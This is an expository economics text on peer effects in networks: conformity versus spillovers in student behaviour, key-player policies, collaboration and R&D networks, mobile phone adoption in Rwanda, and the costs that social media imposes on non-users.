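If students respond to the average of their friends instead of the sum, centrality shouldn't matter much. *Endogenous Peer Effects: Local Aggregate or Local Average?* (Liu, Patacchini and Zenou, 2014) compared the two versions using Add Health data. It found that students conformed to their friends' average in how hard they studied, while both the sum and the average mattered for sport.

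Boucher, Rendall and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects*, leave the sum aside and ask which friends count. They replace the average by

(average of a_j^β)^(1/β),

taken over a student's friends j. With β = 1 this is the ordinary average. As β rises it moves towards the most active friend, and as β falls it moves towards the least active one. For three friends who do 1, 2 and 3, it is 2 with β = 1, 2.38 with β = 3.9, and 2.99 with β = 372. Actions are still complements, and the equilibrium is unique if the total response to friends is below one for one.

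They also allow for two motives. In the spillover model, a friend's effort makes one's own effort more productive, as in Ruth and Tom's paper. In the conformist model, people dislike acting differently from their friends. With β = 1, the two motives lead to the same kind of best response but have very different implications for welfare.

Suppose that Ruth and Tom each choose 1 plus a quarter of what the other does, so both do 1.333. If they respond to each other because of a spillover, each would do 1 alone, and the optimum is 2 each. If they respond because of conformity, each would also do 1.333 alone, and neither needs a subsidy because their choices already match. An observer who sees them only together cannot tell which explanation is true.

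Boucher and colleagues therefore use the 14 or 15 per cent of students who reported no friends to estimate the taste for conformity. A student who wants to match her friends gives less weight to her own circumstances than a student with no friends. If a change in background shifts an isolated student's outcome by 1 and a connected student's by 0.66 before she responds to her friends, the taste for conformity is 0.34. This method assumes that, apart from conformity, background affects both kinds of student in the same way, which Boucher and colleagues acknowledge can be a strong assumption.

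They estimated the model for ten activities, using data on over 70,000 students from 134 schools. The last column of the table shows how strongly students seem to respond to their friends when the researcher assumes that only the friends' average matters.

| Activity | β | Spillover | Conformity | Response to the average, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 372 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Self-esteem | 22 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
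| Exercise | 8.1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Study effort | 3.9 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Clubs | 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Risky behaviour | 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Smoking | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Drinking | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Fighting | 74 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Trouble at school | −386 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

For grades, students seem to follow the friend with the highest marks, and for trouble at school, the friend who causes the least. Risky behaviour was the only activity for which Boucher and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that students follow the average of their friends. The paper's text also lists fighting among the activities where the least active friends matter, but its estimate of 74 for fighting suggests that the most active friends do.

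Some of these results are fragile. Re-estimating the model without the isolated students, and without separating the two motives, raised β for drinking from 0.4 to 4.3, with a standard error of 3.2, so it is unclear whether heavy or light drinkers set the standard. For smoking, the second estimate is 0.95 with a standard error of 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from 1, the value at which the standard is the average.

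Boucher and colleagues estimate the response to the average at 0.64 for clubs, with a standard error of 0.03. Bramoullé and colleagues got 0.47 from the same survey, with a standard error eight times as large. Much of the gain in precision probably comes from leaving δ out of the equation, which assumes that friends' parents can affect a student only through what the friends do. If δ is positive, the estimate of complementarity includes some of that effect. The same applies to the 0.59 for grades, which is far higher than one would expect from the studies with random classmates.

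### How the answer changes policy

Suppose Ruth has two friends, Tom with a grade average of 3.5 and Vera with 2.0, and a tutor can raise either friend's average by 0.4. If Ruth responds to the mean of their grades, helping either friend raises that mean by 0.2. Her own grades then rise by 0.12, using the estimated total response of 0.58 for grades when β is fixed at 1. If she responds only to the better of the two, with the total response of 0.38 in the table, helping Tom raises her grades by 0.15 and helping Vera has no effect on them.

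Boucher and colleagues simulated the subsidies and taxes that would bring about the social optimum in the schools. With β fixed at 1, the planner subsidises every student's grades. With the estimated β, a large share of students get nothing because they aren't the best student in anyone's circle of friends, while a few get large subsidies. The largest go to the best student in a weak group. A student with a GPA of 1.5 whose friends have 1.2 to 1.5 gets much more than one with 3.8 whose friends have 3.3 to 3.8. Part of this difference arises because grades are capped at 4.0, which leaves the second student little room to improve.

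For study effort, where conformity dominates, the planner taxes some of the most studious students in both versions, because they make their friends feel behind. But if students are influenced mainly by their hard-working friends, fewer of them pay the tax and more receive a subsidy. For risky behaviour, with β fixed at 1, the planner subsidises some cautious students to take more risks, so that they fit in better. With β at 0.8, the planner mostly taxes.

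These results do not justify a tax on homework, and the authors warn against taking the exact estimates at face value, mainly because the analysis treats friendships as given. The simulations are more useful for showing that the same data can support quite different policies, depending on which friends a researcher assumes influence students.

### Delinquency and the key player

In *Who Is the Key Player?*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied the theory of the key player, the person whose removal lowers total activity the most, to the Add Health data on juvenile delinquency. Because delinquents don't choose their friends at random, the researchers also modelled how friendships form. They predicted each friendship from characteristics the two students already had, and let the remaining students make and drop friends after a removal, which the original formula does not allow. The key player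 was not necessarily the most active delinquent.

The key-player calculation assumes that people respond to the sum of what their friends do. If identical people respond to the average instead, removing one of them lowers total delinquency only by what she did herself, unless she was somebody's only friend. And if students respond to the friend who causes the least trouble, as the estimate by Boucher and colleagues suggests for trouble at school, expelling the worst troublemaker would change almost nobody else's behaviour. Anyone planning to remove key players therefore needs evidence on how people respond to their friends before mapping the network.

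### Scientists, inventors and allied firms

Research partnerships are better recorded than friendships, because papers list their co-authors and patents list their co-inventors. *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks* uses these records to examine whether the outputs of collaborators in cancer research are complements, and whether a person's own publishing and patenting are complements or substitutes.

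The data cover 947 inventors with patents filed between 2006 and 2009, and about 1,000 to 1,200 authors who published in 2010 and 2011, depending on how the researchers divide the network into communities. Papers are weighted by citations and patents by a measure of novelty. Because productive people seek out productive partners, the researchers follow Lee and colleagues and predict each link from features such as sharing an institution, an ethnic background or earlier collaborators. They then construct the instruments from the predicted network instead of the real one.

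Collaborators' outputs are weak complements in both networks. The study measures output on a nearly logarithmic scale, so its estimates can be read roughly as percentage changes. If one co-inventor's output rises by 10 per cent, an inventor's own output rises by about 0.3 per cent. The figure for co-authors is about 0.1 per cent. In the model, people respond to the sum of their partners' outputs, so if ten co-inventors each raised their output by 10 per cent, the inventor's own would rise by about 3 per cent.

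Among authors, the ordinary instruments failed a standard test for some ways of dividing the network, while instruments based on predicted links passed. Using predicted links left the estimate about the same or raised it, so authors' choice of partners, which these links correct for, doesn't seem to have inflated it. Predicted links between authors at the same institution may still carry a correlated effect, such as that of sharing a well-equipped laboratory.

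The evidence on publishing and patenting is less clear. A person's scientific output is associated with higher inventive output (estimate 0.05, standard error 0.02). The estimate in the other direction, from inventive to scientific output, is −0.13 (standard error 0.10), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that science drives invention and not the reverse.

That may be right, but the 95 per cent interval for the second effect runs from about −0.33 to 0.07, which includes the 0.05 found for the first. The paper's theoretical model also uses a single number for both directions. The timing is awkward too, because the finding that science raises invention comes from comparing patents with later publications. The researchers justify this by the delays that firms impose on publishing.

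Firms that are research partners may also be competitors. König, Liu and Zenou (2019), in *R&D Networks*, estimated a model in which research alliances lower the partners' costs while firms compete in the product market. They combined a panel of alliances with companies' annual reports. To separate influence from common circumstances, they took the random-shock approach, using changes in the tax treatment of research, which shift one firm's spending without directly changing its partner's incentives. They found that a firm gained from its partners' research and lost from its product-market rivals' output.

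They then used the estimates to calculate the best research subsidy rate for each firm, taking into account customers as well as profits, and compared these rates with a single rate for all firms. Separate rates can't do worse than a common one, since a planner could set them equal. They can do better because a firm's research is worth more to society when its partners can use it and when it doesn't mainly take sales from competitors. The best rate may therefore be lower for a large firm with few alliances than for a smaller one with many.

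### Mobile phones in Rwanda

The studies so far concern how much people do, whereas with a telephone the choice is whether to have one at all. Friends may buy phones in the same month because of a price cut or a new mast, without influencing each other. In *The Adoption of Network Goods*, Björkegren (2019) avoided this problem by using call records from nearly all of Rwanda's mobile phone subscribers over four and a half years. Subscribers paid for their calls, so the calls show how much they valued reaching each contact. He could then work out what a phone was worth to someone from how she later used it, instead of inferring the link between friends' choices from when they bought their phones.

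With these values he simulated when each person would have bought a phone under different policies. Because the choices are complements, there may be several equilibria. He found the lowest and highest with Topkis's procedure, starting from very late and very early adoption, which gives a range for each policy's effects.

The government had required the operator to serve rural areas. Björkegren estimates that this lowered the operator's profit but raised total welfare, because people in the cities also gained when their rural relatives got a signal. A firm that builds masts only where they pay for themselves ignores most of what subscribers gain from one another.

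A tax on handsets stops some people from buying, which makes a phone less useful to their contacts, some of whom then delay buying one. Calculations that ignore this effect on contacts understate the cost of the tax to society by a factor of up to 3.12 while the network is growing. If the government had taxed use instead of handsets, the surplus of poorer users would have been at least 26 per cent higher.

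### Social media that users would pay to see vanish

When a phone network grows, phone owners benefit and people without phones suffer little harm. Other products make life worse for people who don't use them, so having many users doesn't prove that such a product benefits those users. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an experiment with American college students about TikTok and Instagram.

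Researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked about a deactivation that would include the other students at the participants' university. The answers had real consequences for some participants, which gave students a reason to answer truthfully.

| Average value per user | TikTok | Instagram |
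|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

The usual measure of a product's value to its users is the one in the first row, which is large and positive. The second row has the opposite sign because users on average would prefer that nobody had the product. The difference between the two rows is the harm of being left out. The average TikTok user loses $59 by leaving alone and gains $28 if everyone leaves, so other people's use of the platform makes someone who is off it $87 worse off. For Instagram the figure is $57.

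Students face the same problem as countries that buy missile systems. A student would pay for everyone to leave the platform together, but she can't bring that about alone, and deleting only her own account gives her the worst outcome. The amounts are averages for college students over four weeks. Over a longer period, the value of leaving together might well be higher if students found other ways to keep in touch, or lower if they came to miss the videos.
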